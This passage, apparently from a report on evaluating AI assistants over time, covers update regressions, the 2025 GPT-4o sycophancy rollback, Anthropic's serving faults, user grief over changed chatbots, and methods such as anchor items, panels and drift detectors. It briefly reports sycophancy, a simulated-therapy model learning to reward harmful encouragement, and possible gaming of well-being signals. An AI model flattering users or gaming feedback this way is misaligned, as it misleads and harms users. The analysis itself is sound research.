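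Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a model's low confidence in its correct answers predicts which of them an updated version will get wrong. For updates of small models with public weights, low confidence predicted these new errors fairly well on a large multiple-choice test. It was a much weaker predictor on programming problems, and for some updates no better than chance. If programmers' sense of where a model struggles resembles the model's own confidence, it would be a poor guide to the next version's errors.

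The share of correct answers that an update breaks depends on how people word the request. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether search results are relevant. After an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the model got wrong 4.8% of the judgements it had previously got right with one prompt, and 11.5% with another. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months, so people who relied on these models had little time to learn where each one failed.

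### Two failures in 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update that flattered users had generally done well in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts. In a small A/B test, where some users got the new version and others kept the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

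OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, including an extra training signal from user ratings, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. This change in users' tasks made the gap in testing more serious, because flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a partner than to someone who wants a recipe.

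A few months later, Anthropic had the opposite problem, with users complaining while its evaluations found nothing wrong. In early August 2025 people began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

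- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
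- In late August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. As a result, a model sometimes left the most probable next word out of consideration.

The average quality of Sonnet 4's answers would barely have changed in the first weeks of the routing fault. Even if every misrouted request had produced a bad answer, the share of good answers would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. But about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the incident, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Some people therefore had a much worse assistant while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

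Anthropic also attributes the delay to its evaluations, which missed the problems users were describing because the results were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It adds that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared.

Complaints can also rise without any fault, as the Arena votes on unchanged models suggest. But Anthropic's users were getting worse answers from a model whose name had not changed, and a team that attributed their complaints to higher standards would have left the faults in place. Anthropic does not estimate how many complaints the faults caused, so rising standards could still explain some of them. Satisfied users are not proof that an update is sound either, since users in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update seemed content with a version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw.

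### Grief over a changed companion

Users learn a system's manner as well as its abilities, and some become attached to it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied what happens when an update changes that manner, in a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a report for the university's news site, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the AI companion app Replika, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

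In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, ChatGPT moved to GPT-5, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less sycophantic. The share of Reddit posts with negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. The researchers analyzed only posts and had no clinical assessments, and Reddit users are probably more devoted to these products than most users.

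The percentages also describe posts rather than people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, an earlier working paper (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that posts on Replika's forums rose from 93 a day to 374 after the update. If upset users post more and contented ones do not, the negative share rises even if few people have changed their opinion, which is another composition effect.

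Still, the change in the app very likely caused the reaction. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise in negativity at the same time in 2022, or after a different Replika update. They also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty expressed sadness over changes in the user's Replika, and 40 over losing it altogether. Severe distress was much rarer than disappointment. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it.

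The working paper also reports experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 50.6, compared with 8.5 for those who imagined no change.

Even improvements could feel like a loss. In another of these experiments, with 302 users, mourning averaged 13.9 when nothing changed and 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language. It reached 40.0 when the companion became able to talk to thousands more people at once and to be in love with hundreds of them. Most participants agreed that this companion was technically more capable. Participants were rating imagined events, and may have misjudged how they would really feel.

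On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, expressing both grief and practical objections, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

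*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work; some did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". People like this had learned the model's quirks and built their prompts around them, so they lost that effort even if GPT-5 was better. They also had to start exploring again, as some WildChat users seem to have done when they moved to GPT-4.

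Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were about twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Part of this link may come from shared vocabulary, since talk of lost choice and talk of rights are close in meaning. The sample consists of people who used a protest hashtag, so it can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users minded the change.

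### Making updates less disruptive

Microsoft's design guidelines advise developers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system's behaviour. For classifiers, developers can do this by penalising new errors. Personality is more difficult because users may be attached to traits that developers have good reason to change. The GPT-4o that people mourned was warmer than its successor but also more sycophantic. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering people has to disappoint those who have come to expect it, so a disruptive update is not always a mistake.

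Announcing a change takes relatively little effort. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations. There is little evidence that announcements help. Replika removed its feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 beforehand, and negative posts rose less on the ChatGPT forum than on Replika's. But users of an app built for intimate relationships would probably have reacted more strongly anyway, and the advance publicity for GPT-5 did not prevent a protest.

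Users may need help with a change as well as notice of it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress and grief on Reddit. Several of these reactions were worse where users lacked support during the transition. This is a correlation, so the disruptions with little support may also have been more severe in other ways.

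Better evidence supports keeping old versions available. In the experiment with the cold companion, an option to return to the original reduced mourning from 50.6 to 39.0, still far above the level for an unchanged companion. But among people who imagined no change, the same option raised mourning from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Lai suggests other ways to retire a model less abruptly, such as archives and tools for carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model, but did not test them.

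Reverting an update can also break what users have learned to expect. In the study of relevance judgements, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct answers, but moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. A user who had adjusted to Llama 3.1 would therefore face a larger break from the reversal than from the original update.

Sheng and Lu tried a compromise, sending only the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, this gave a clear net gain only once, because the old model also failed on some requests that the new one would have got right. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They chose the warning signal for each case after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

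Developers can also test for lost abilities before a release. Xu and Wu suggest that companies build acceptance tests from their own workloads and check the result on each item as well as the average. Repeating the questions makes this expensive, since their 900 questions required 135,000 answers from three models. Anthropic has said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve real users, which could catch faults that appear only after release. OpenAI has said that problems with behaviour, including personality, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it will give more weight to testers' impressions. Neither company's account includes evidence of how well the new procedures work.

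Item-by-item tests can find losses only on the kinds of cases they contain. If the accountant had saved the 80 invoices that the old version got right and run them through the new one, all 15 new errors would have appeared on the first day. But those invoices were all domestic, so the accountant still would not have learned that the foreign ones no longer needed checking.

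## Telling a change in users from a change in the system

The accountant can test a new version on saved invoices because every invoice has a right answer. For most answers from a writing assistant, someone has to decide whether they are good, so a different result can come from the judge as well as from the system. To separate the two, an operator has to keep one thing fixed while the others change. The common designs fix different things:

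| Design | What stays the same | What an operator can learn | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging saved answers again | The answers | Whether the judges have changed | The change affects old and new answers equally |
| Comparing two models side by side | The judge and the moment | Which model is better | Any change in the judge affects both models equally |
| Following a panel | The people | Whether individuals or the user base changed | The people one can follow resemble the rest |
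| Reweighting | The task mix | Whether results on the same tasks changed | Tasks with the same label are as hard as before |
| Re-rating the past (the "then-test") | The standard | Whether people's standards changed | People remember the past accurately |
| Running a drift detector | A sample of old data | Whether new data differ from old | The data include whatever has changed |

### Judging saved answers again

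In the earlier example, users approved 80% of the writing assistant's answers in both January and June. Suppose the operator saved the January answers. In June, the operator mixes these saved answers, called anchor items, with new ones, hides the dates, and asks the same people to judge them all.

| | Judged in January | Judged in June |
|---|---|---|
| January's answers | 80% | 68% |
| June's answers | unknown | 80% |

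January's answers have not changed, so their fall of 12 points comes from the judges. In June, the same people judged both sets at the same time, so the 12-point difference between the sets comes from the system. The flat score is the sum of the two:

(80 − 68) + (68 − 80) = 12 − 12 = 0

The share of answers that users accept can stay the same even when both the system and its users have changed. For example, if January's answers are spread evenly between 40 and 90 on a quality scale from 0 to 100, and users accept those above 50, they accept 80% of answers. If every answer then gains six points and users raise their bar to 56, they still accept 80%.

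The unknown cell is the score January's users would have given June's answers, which did not exist yet. If June's higher standards lower the scores of old and new answers by the same 12 points, as in the example with evenly spread answers, June's answers would have scored 92% in January, and the system gained 12 points by either month's standards. But suppose the update made most answers excellent and left the worst ones as bad as ever, so that 80% of June's answers easily meet both months' standards and 20% meet neither. June's answers would then have scored 80% in January too, and the system gained 12 points by June's standards but nothing by January's. The operator therefore has to state which standards a reported gain refers to.

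Anchors should therefore cover the same range of quality as the new answers. In the study of research ideas described earlier, the repeated idea scored much higher than the AI ideas whose ratings it was meant to correct.

Judges' memories can also distort the result. If judges recognise a quarter of the old answers and repeat their January verdicts, approval of the anchors falls by only 9 points, to 71%. The operator would then underestimate both the change in standards and the system's improvement by 3 points. The operator can avoid this by giving each judge January answers that someone else judged, provided it assigns them at random. Old answers can also lose approval because they look dated, for instance if they quote last winter's prices.

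A few dozen anchors are not enough to measure a change reliably. Suppose people reverse 26% of their verdicts, as the annotators did in two weeks, and each anchor gets one new verdict. The measured fall of 12 points would then have a margin of error of about 14 points with 50 anchors and about 7 points with 200.

Many companies use a language model to judge their product's answers, and the model's vendor can change it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing such a change from a decline in the product. Before monitoring starts, people score 200 answers, called anchors. The judging model then rescores one anchor after every fifth live answer. One alarm monitors the scores of live answers, and another monitors the gap between the model's scores and the human scores on the anchors. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the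 live alarm, the method attributes the change to the judging model. If only the live alarm goes off in that time, the method attributes the change to the product.

Li tested this on simulated streams built from two datasets with human ratings. When a slightly more generous model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge artificially harsher and used the smaller anchor set with a short waiting period, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the live alarm went off long before the anchor alarm.

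This method assumes that the human scores on the anchors stay correct. If users raise their standards while the judging model stays the same, the gap does not change and neither alarm goes off. For this reason, Li recommends renewing the anchors periodically. People have to judge the anchors again to detect a change in users.

### Comparing an assistant with an unchanged model

Saved answers cover only old requests, so an operator can also keep an old model running and have it answer new requests alongside the current one. Suppose approval of the current assistant falls from 80% to 74%, while approval of the unchanged model falls from 70% to 60% on the same requests. Something outside the two models has lowered approval by 10 points, so changes to the current assistant have raised its approval by 4 points.

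This correction removes the effects of both harder requests and stricter judges, so it is useful for measuring the system, but it can't show which of them caused the 10-point fall. Chen and colleagues point out that saved pairs of prompts and answers are a stricter anchor because they fix the task too. With either anchor, the subtraction is correct only if the outside change affected both models equally. The similar trends of the models on Chatbot Arena supported this assumption.

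When people choose between two answers shown together, no subtraction is necessary because they judge both by the same standard, as in the earlier example of links and named sources. For the same reason, their choice doesn't show how high that standard is. Suppose the old model's answers have a quality of 60 and the new model's have a quality of 70. A user would accept both at a standard of 55 and reject both at a standard of 75, but would prefer the new model in either case. The new model could therefore win 100% of comparisons whether all users are satisfied with its answers or none are.

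Leaderboards built from such choices have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale, which originated in chess. If the ratings of two models are R_a and R_b, the expected score of model a against model b is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_a − R_b) / 400)).

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. The researchers set GPT-4's June 2023 version at 1,000, but any other number would have worked as well. No point on the scale means "good enough", so a model could rank first even if users found every model on the list unacceptable.

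On Chatbot Arena, the two kinds of judgement also interfere with each other, because a voter who says both answers are bad doesn't choose between them. As voters become stricter, more comparisons drop out of the count of wins. If the weaker model would have won an unusually large share of those comparisons, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins rises even though neither model has changed. Chen and colleagues suggest asking two questions about every pair: which answer is better, to track the ranking, and whether each one is acceptable, to track satisfaction.

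### Following the same people

A monthly survey of current users describes the present user base, but each survey reaches partly different people. A panel, a group of the same people measured repeatedly, shows whether individuals have changed. With records that identify each user, an analyst can divide a trend into three parts:

change in average = (S₂ − S₁) + j · (J₂ − S₂) + d · (S₁ − D₁)

- S₁ and S₂ are the average scores of people who stayed, at the start and at the end.
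- J₂ is the average score of people who joined, and j is their share of users at the end.
- D₁ is the average score of people who later departed, and d is their share of users at the start.

Suppose that in January, the 75% of users who will stay approve 85% of answers, and the 25% who will leave approve 65%. The average is 80%. By June, those who stayed approve 82%. Newcomers, now 40% of users, approve 77%, and the average is again 80%. The decline among those who stayed lowers the average by 3 points, arrivals lower it by 0.4 × (82 − 77) = 2 points, and departures raise it by 0.25 × (85 − 65) = 5 points. The departure of dissatisfied users, a composition effect, has hidden the decline among those who stayed.

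The difference of −3 points can still come from the system, from people's standards and criteria, or from their tasks. To find out which, an operator could ask the panel to judge anchors as well.

Panels also leave out many of the people who matter most, such as those who try a product once or twice and give up. Hicke and Tomlinson had to drop anyone active on fewer than four days from their analysis of success and complexity so they could compare the beginning and end of each person's history. They also couldn't tell whether someone had quit or was just taking a long break, because their data stopped on an arbitrary date.

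Analysts also need to recognise the same person across conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded 3,099 network addresses from the WildChat data that looked shared, for example because their conversations came from more than three countries. These addresses accounted for about 677,000 conversations. Some shared addresses probably remained, and a person who changed networks would count as one user leaving and another arriving.

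Even a perfect panel mixes the effect of experience with the effect of the date, because everyone in it gains experience as the months pass. Comparing people who use the product at different rates helps separate the two. On Chatbot Arena, the rejection rate within the same identifier rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, or 1.50 after adjusting for how many votes the identifier had already cast. Experience on the site, as far as vote counts measure it, therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the rise.

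### Reweighting to a fixed task mix

To remove the effect of a changing task mix, an analyst calculates the success rate for each kind of task and averages the rates using the same shares every month:

fixed-mix score = Σ m₀(x) · s(x), summed over all kinds of task x

Here m₀(x) is the chosen share for each kind of task and s(x) is the current success rate on it. In the earlier example, an assistant succeeded on 90% of emails and 40% of reports in January, when emails were 80% of requests. In June it succeeded on 95% of emails and 65% of reports, but emails were 50% of requests. The raw score was 80% both times.

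| Task mix used for both months | January | June | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's (80% emails) | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| June's (50% emails) | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Both gains are correct. The assistant improved most at writing reports, so the gain is larger for people who write many of them. January's mix is appropriate for comparing June's scores with older published ones, and June's mix is appropriate for estimating how much the improvement helps current users.

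Reweighting fails when people redefine their tasks, and it also makes results less precise. Suppose debugging tasks are 10 of the 100 in a test but 40% of current use. After reweighting, each debugging task counts six times as much as each of the other 90, and the result is only about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted tasks. If the ten debugging tasks all happen to be unusual, reweighting magnifies the error.

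### How large a change has to be

When someone scores an answer 7 in January and 5 in June, their standard may have risen, or they may just be inconsistent. Health researchers handle this problem with the smallest detectable change. de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give the formulas:

SEM = SD · √(1 − R)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 · √2 · SEM

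SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. R is the reliability, which is 1 if repeated ratings agree perfectly and 0 if they are all noise. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical error in one rating. A change is the difference between two ratings, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large. The factor 1.96 sets the threshold so that noise alone would exceed it only 5% of the time.

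Suppose users rate answers out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 2 × √0.25 = 1, and the smallest detectable change for one person is 2.8 points. If everyone becomes stricter and gives half a point less, the change is too small to detect in any one person's ratings. For the average of n people, the threshold is divided by √n, because their independent errors partly cancel. With 100 people it is 0.28 points, so the half-point fall is detectable.

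Real questionnaires have similar gaps between the two thresholds. According to *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of long-distance runners, a severity score has to change by about 35 points in one runner to exceed random error, but by only 4.45 points in the average of 62 runners. Those 62 runners reported the same overall level of limitation both times, yet their average score fell by 7.68 points. That fall was too large to be random error in the average, but in a single runner it would have been within random error.

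For the scientists who rated the same research idea twice, the threshold is about 4.4 points for an individual and 0.55 for all 63 together. Their average rise was 0.44, which is below the group threshold.

A change can pass the threshold without being important, as de Vet and colleagues stress. With a million users, an operator can detect a shift far too small for anyone to care about. To decide which changes matter, the operator needs outside evidence, such as how much scores differ between people who renew a subscription and people who cancel.

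Averaging also does not remove errors that many people share. A news story or a fault on the site can affect everyone in the same week. When Chen and colleagues allowed for these weekly disturbances, the standard error of their monthly trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 points.

The reliability R is hard to estimate because it should be based on repeated ratings from people whose opinions have not changed. If the ratings are months apart, real changes of mind lower R, raise the threshold and make drift harder to detect. If they are minutes apart, people remember their first score and seem more reliable than they are.

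### Asking people to re-rate the past

Response shift researchers often use the then-test, in which people rate their present state and then rate their starting state again by their current standard. The difference between the two ratings of the starting state is supposed to measure recalibration, the change in their internal standard.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) reports a then-test with 101 older hospital patients. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients rated their health at 63.2 on average after admission and 72.5 at discharge, a gain of about 9 points. When asked at discharge to rate their health at admission again, they gave an average of only 45.7, which implies a gain of about 27 points. Someone using the then-test would attribute the difference between the two gains to a change in the patients' standards.

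The patients may simply have misremembered, so McPhail and Haines also asked them which score they had given at admission. The patients recalled 47.5 on average, about 16 points too low. After correcting for this error, the researchers found a gain of 11.0 points, close to the original 9, and concluded that recall bias explained much of the disagreement.

The arithmetic of the correction makes this conclusion less secure:

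(now − then-test) + (recalled − original) = (now − original) + (recalled − then-test)

If a patient gives the same answer to both questions about the past, the corrected change equals the simple change. Patients answered the two questions in succession, and their average answers differed by less than two points. They may have treated "how were you?" and "what did you say?" as the same question. A patient whose standard had changed could make that mistake as easily as one with a poor memory, so the correction can remove real recalibration along with the recall error.

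Interviews cast further doubt on the then-test. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period and described the patient's condition in the same way as the original answers. Patients also often compared themselves with something different in the then-test than they had minutes earlier, when rating their present state. The test is used because these two ratings are supposed to share a standard, but they don't reliably do so.

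Memory may not be the whole explanation, however. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) found that knee surgery patients looking back one or two years rated their presurgery knees 3 to 18 points worse than they had at the time. In related interviews, patients who saw their original scores mostly attributed the difference to a new perspective. Still, Marmura and colleagues say that no valid method separates recalibration from recall error.

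Their results also show how an average can hide individual shifts. On the scale for sport, the average shift was only 2.9 points, but after a year 32% of patients rated their earlier state more than ten points lower than they had originally, and 27% rated it more than ten points higher.

An AI operator can often avoid the recall problem because the assistant's old answers are on file, whereas a patient's earlier pain can't be observed again. Instead of asking users in June how good the assistant was in January, the operator can show them the January answers and ask them to judge those. This turns the then-test into a test with anchor items. Some things leave no record, such as what a user expected in January, so it is safer to ask about them in January.

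### Statistical drift detectors

Drift detectors are programs that compare new data with old and raise an alarm when they differ. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares two common types. Error-based detectors, such as DDM and Page–Hinkley, monitor a model's mistakes. Input-based detectors monitor the model's inputs instead. One such detector trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

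Oda tested the detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 examples. Halfway through, either the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed (real drift), only the inputs changed (virtual drift), or nothing changed. The input-based detector missed every change in the rule. The error-based detectors often noticed those changes but also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, because a model can make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. Engineers who retrained after such an alarm would waste effort. In one test of virtual drift, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

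The detector that Oda proposes trains two classifiers to distinguish old examples from recent ones. One receives only the inputs, while the other also receives the right answers. If the right answers help, the rule has changed:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Z records whether an example is old or recent, X is the input, and Y is the right answer. I(Z; X) measures how much the inputs alone reveal about Z, and I(Z; Y | X) measures how much more the answers reveal once the inputs are known. If only the inputs have changed, I(Z; Y | X) is zero. The detector made no errors in 40 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. When old and new inputs hardly overlap, the detector reports that they are not comparable, because nobody can check whether a rule still holds for cases that no longer occur.

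This detector needs current right answers. When Oda delayed them by 2,000 examples, the detector detected changes in the rule 2,000 examples later. For an AI assistant, the right answers would be fresh judgements from users. An operator could run an error-based detector on the rate of thumbs-down ratings, but any of the five causes of a changed score can raise that rate, so an alarm alone would not identify the cause.

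Checking continually also produces false alarms, because each check is another chance to be wrong. When Li repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, it raised an alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset. Li's method avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and it raises an alarm only if the bets multiply the starting money a hundredfold. If nothing has changed, a series of fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever doing this, however often anyone checks. Running ten such series, one in each direction for each of five qualities, keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%.

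Without current labels, a drift detector can monitor only the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such a detector can find virtual drift, or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but not a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) warns that input-based detectors can also react to changes in irrelevant features.

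A change in an assistant's inputs can trigger an alarm even when users still want the same thing. They may have started writing longer prompts for the same job, or a new script may be sending thousands of identical requests. What users want can also change without any change in the inputs. A manager who has always typed "summarise this report" may now expect the assistant to check every figure, and an input-based detector will miss this because the words are the same.

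## Following users over months and revising the measure

The operator can learn what the manager now expects only by asking. To notice such changes in time, an operator has to stay in contact with users for months. The operator then has to decide what to do with a measure that no longer matches what users expect. Researchers have published more plans for this kind of work than results from it.

### Trials, field studies and simulated users

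Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Google, compare three ways of gathering data about long-term use:

| Method | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Random assignment shows whether the system caused a change, and researchers can pair conversation logs with established questionnaires | People drop out, those who know they are being recorded may behave differently, and most trials last only weeks |
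| Field studies | People behave naturally, and the data cover many tasks and kinds of user | They can't establish causes, companies hold most of the data, and users may disclose more than they agreed to share |
| Simulated users | Researchers can test harmful behaviour without exposing anyone to it, and can produce large amounts of data | Simulated people become unrealistic over long periods, repeat stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's training data |

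Researchers already use all three methods. For example, the trial of warm and cold chatbots belongs in the top row, and the Bing Copilot study in the middle one. Mitchell and colleagues propose combining the methods, building datasets that follow the same people for a long time, and using the results in training, but they have not tried this.

One of their reasons is that users' goals change between sessions. Within one conversation, a user usually has a single aim, such as getting advice. Over months, tasks come and go, some without a clear end, and the user's larger aims may change too. A test that scores every session against one fixed goal would count some good answers as failures.

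Studying one very long conversation cannot replace following a user over months, because the timing of remarks also matters. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the topic. The same ten remarks spread over ten weekly sessions are more worrying, although the amount of text is similar. Researchers therefore need logs that record when each session took place.

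### Estimating psychological scales from conversations

Asking thousands of people to fill in a questionnaire every week is expensive, and many would stop answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a language model could use what people write to estimate where they fall on psychological scales, such as those for loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. They concede that such estimates are at best weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. A user who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. Existing scales and safety tests also have a Western bias.

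A model that predicts questionnaire answers from users' wording learns how the two are related at one time, and it doesn't adjust if that relationship changes. For example, satisfied beginners might thank the assistant, while satisfied long-term users send terse commands. If the model was trained on beginners, its satisfaction estimates would fall as users gained experience, even if they were still satisfied. Researchers could check for this by giving the questionnaire again to a small sample every few months and testing whether the model still predicts the answers.

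Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to use these estimates as feedback in training, where Goodhart's law would apply. A system rewarded for signs of well-being in users' messages might learn to get users to write cheerful messages instead of helping them.

### Two evaluation schemes and a plan for shared tools

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how repeated use affects people. An evaluator would choose realistic scenarios, state how a model's behaviour is expected to affect the user, and measure that effect. The evaluator could, for example, give people a questionnaire about decisions they regret, count how often they revise their work, or check whether they later follow the system's advice. A classifier that detects manipulative language in an answer can't show whether the answer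 changed anyone's decision.

The scheme is a set of principles that the paper does not test. To save money, it lets developers run automatic tests for a behaviour alone once experiments with people have linked that behaviour to an effect. But this assumes that the link lasts. In the UK trial, warm chatbots lost most of their early advantage in engagement ratings within a month, so a test based on first impressions would soon have overestimated that advantage.

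*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for testing whether an assistant keeps up with its user. It combines simulated users whose preferences change, structured interviews to find out what they want, and measures of how well the assistant adapts. The interviews are modelled on the questions a librarian asks to work out what a visitor really needs.

They tried a small version with 120 simulated shoppers, built from profiles in a shopping dataset:

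1. The shopper makes a request, such as a moisturiser for sensitive skin.
2. The assistant asks a few questions about budget, brands and features, then recommends products.
3. The shopper returns for a second session with a new request, and the assistant can use what it learned in the first.
4. The simulated shopper scores the recommendations from 1 to 5 for relevance, diversity and novelty.

Average relevance was 4.63 in the first session and 4.45 in the second. It was 4.75 when the shopper moved to a different task within the second session. Novelty stayed around 3.

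The published examples make the relevance scores hard to trust. One shopper asked for a tinted moisturiser and got three untinted ointments. Another asked for magnesium supplements for leg cramps, and the suggestions included a keyboard sticker because of an earlier interest in electronics. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant sometimes relied too heavily on old preferences. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the simulated conversations and scored the results, so it may have missed the assistant's mistakes. The study also didn't compare the assistant with one that had no memory of the first session, so the scores don't show how much remembering it helped.

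The demonstration also tested a change of task more than a change of preference, so it left out the most difficult part of the scheme. Each shopper came back with a new request, but the prompt still described the same person with the same tastes.

Studies with real people need software that runs for months. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned one-day workshop to help researchers prepare such studies. The organisers wanted to work out how often to contact participants without wearing them out, how to log their activity while respecting their privacy, and how to keep a prototype working through bugs and updates. They intended to publish protocol templates, a starter guide and an annotated collection of earlier studies. Ibrahim and colleagues call for a larger effort, with standard platforms for recruiting people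 and recording their conversations, and ways for outside researchers to use companies' data without exposing users.

Both papers propose infrastructure, but neither tests whether it would produce better studies. Shared tools would reduce the cost, but researchers would still have to handle updates carefully. If they fix a bug in week five, every participant's system changes that week, and their ratings may change too. Recording the version used in each conversation would help, and giving the fix to a random half of participants first would show its effect.

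### Can simulated users reveal an unplanned change?

Simulated users can reveal consequences of their rules that the designers did not plan. In the simulated therapy conversations described earlier, the model learned to find the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement, though nobody had told it to. Only the model's behaviour was a surprise, because the researchers had decided in advance how the users would respond.

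Changes in the users themselves are harder to discover through simulation. HorizonBench specifies which preferences can change and what can trigger a change, so it can't show that people change for other reasons or start caring about a quality it left out.

A language model playing a user is less constrained than a list of preferences, and may produce requests its designers never mentioned. But without data from people, researchers can't tell whether such a request reflects real users or a quirk of the model. When people and language models wrote criteria after reading the same answers, the language models rarely added any about errors or omissions. A simulated user could therefore miss criteria that a person would adopt after an embarrassing mistake.

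Simulations are better suited to testing the measure. Researchers can plant a known change, such as a stricter standard from week ten, and see whether the planned survey or alarm would detect it. This can reveal that a method is too insensitive before anyone spends months using it on real people, but it doesn't show how often such changes happen in real life.

### Asking people again

The simplest way to find out whether people's judgements have changed is to ask them again at set times. *Moral Change or Noise?* did this with moral choices. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. In each session, they made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people gave a different answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and they changed their answers more often on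 harder choices.

Repeating a choice within a session helps show how much a user's answers vary at random, because someone who answers differently half an hour later has probably not changed their values. If answers differ more between sessions than within them, random inconsistency is less likely to explain the difference.

The study also shows how quickly a panel can shrink. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. At that rate, an operator who starts with 1,000 users would have about 100 left within two weeks. Those who remain may be more patient, or more in need of the payment, than those who left.

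An operator can instead ask again after an event that might change someone's mind. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this:

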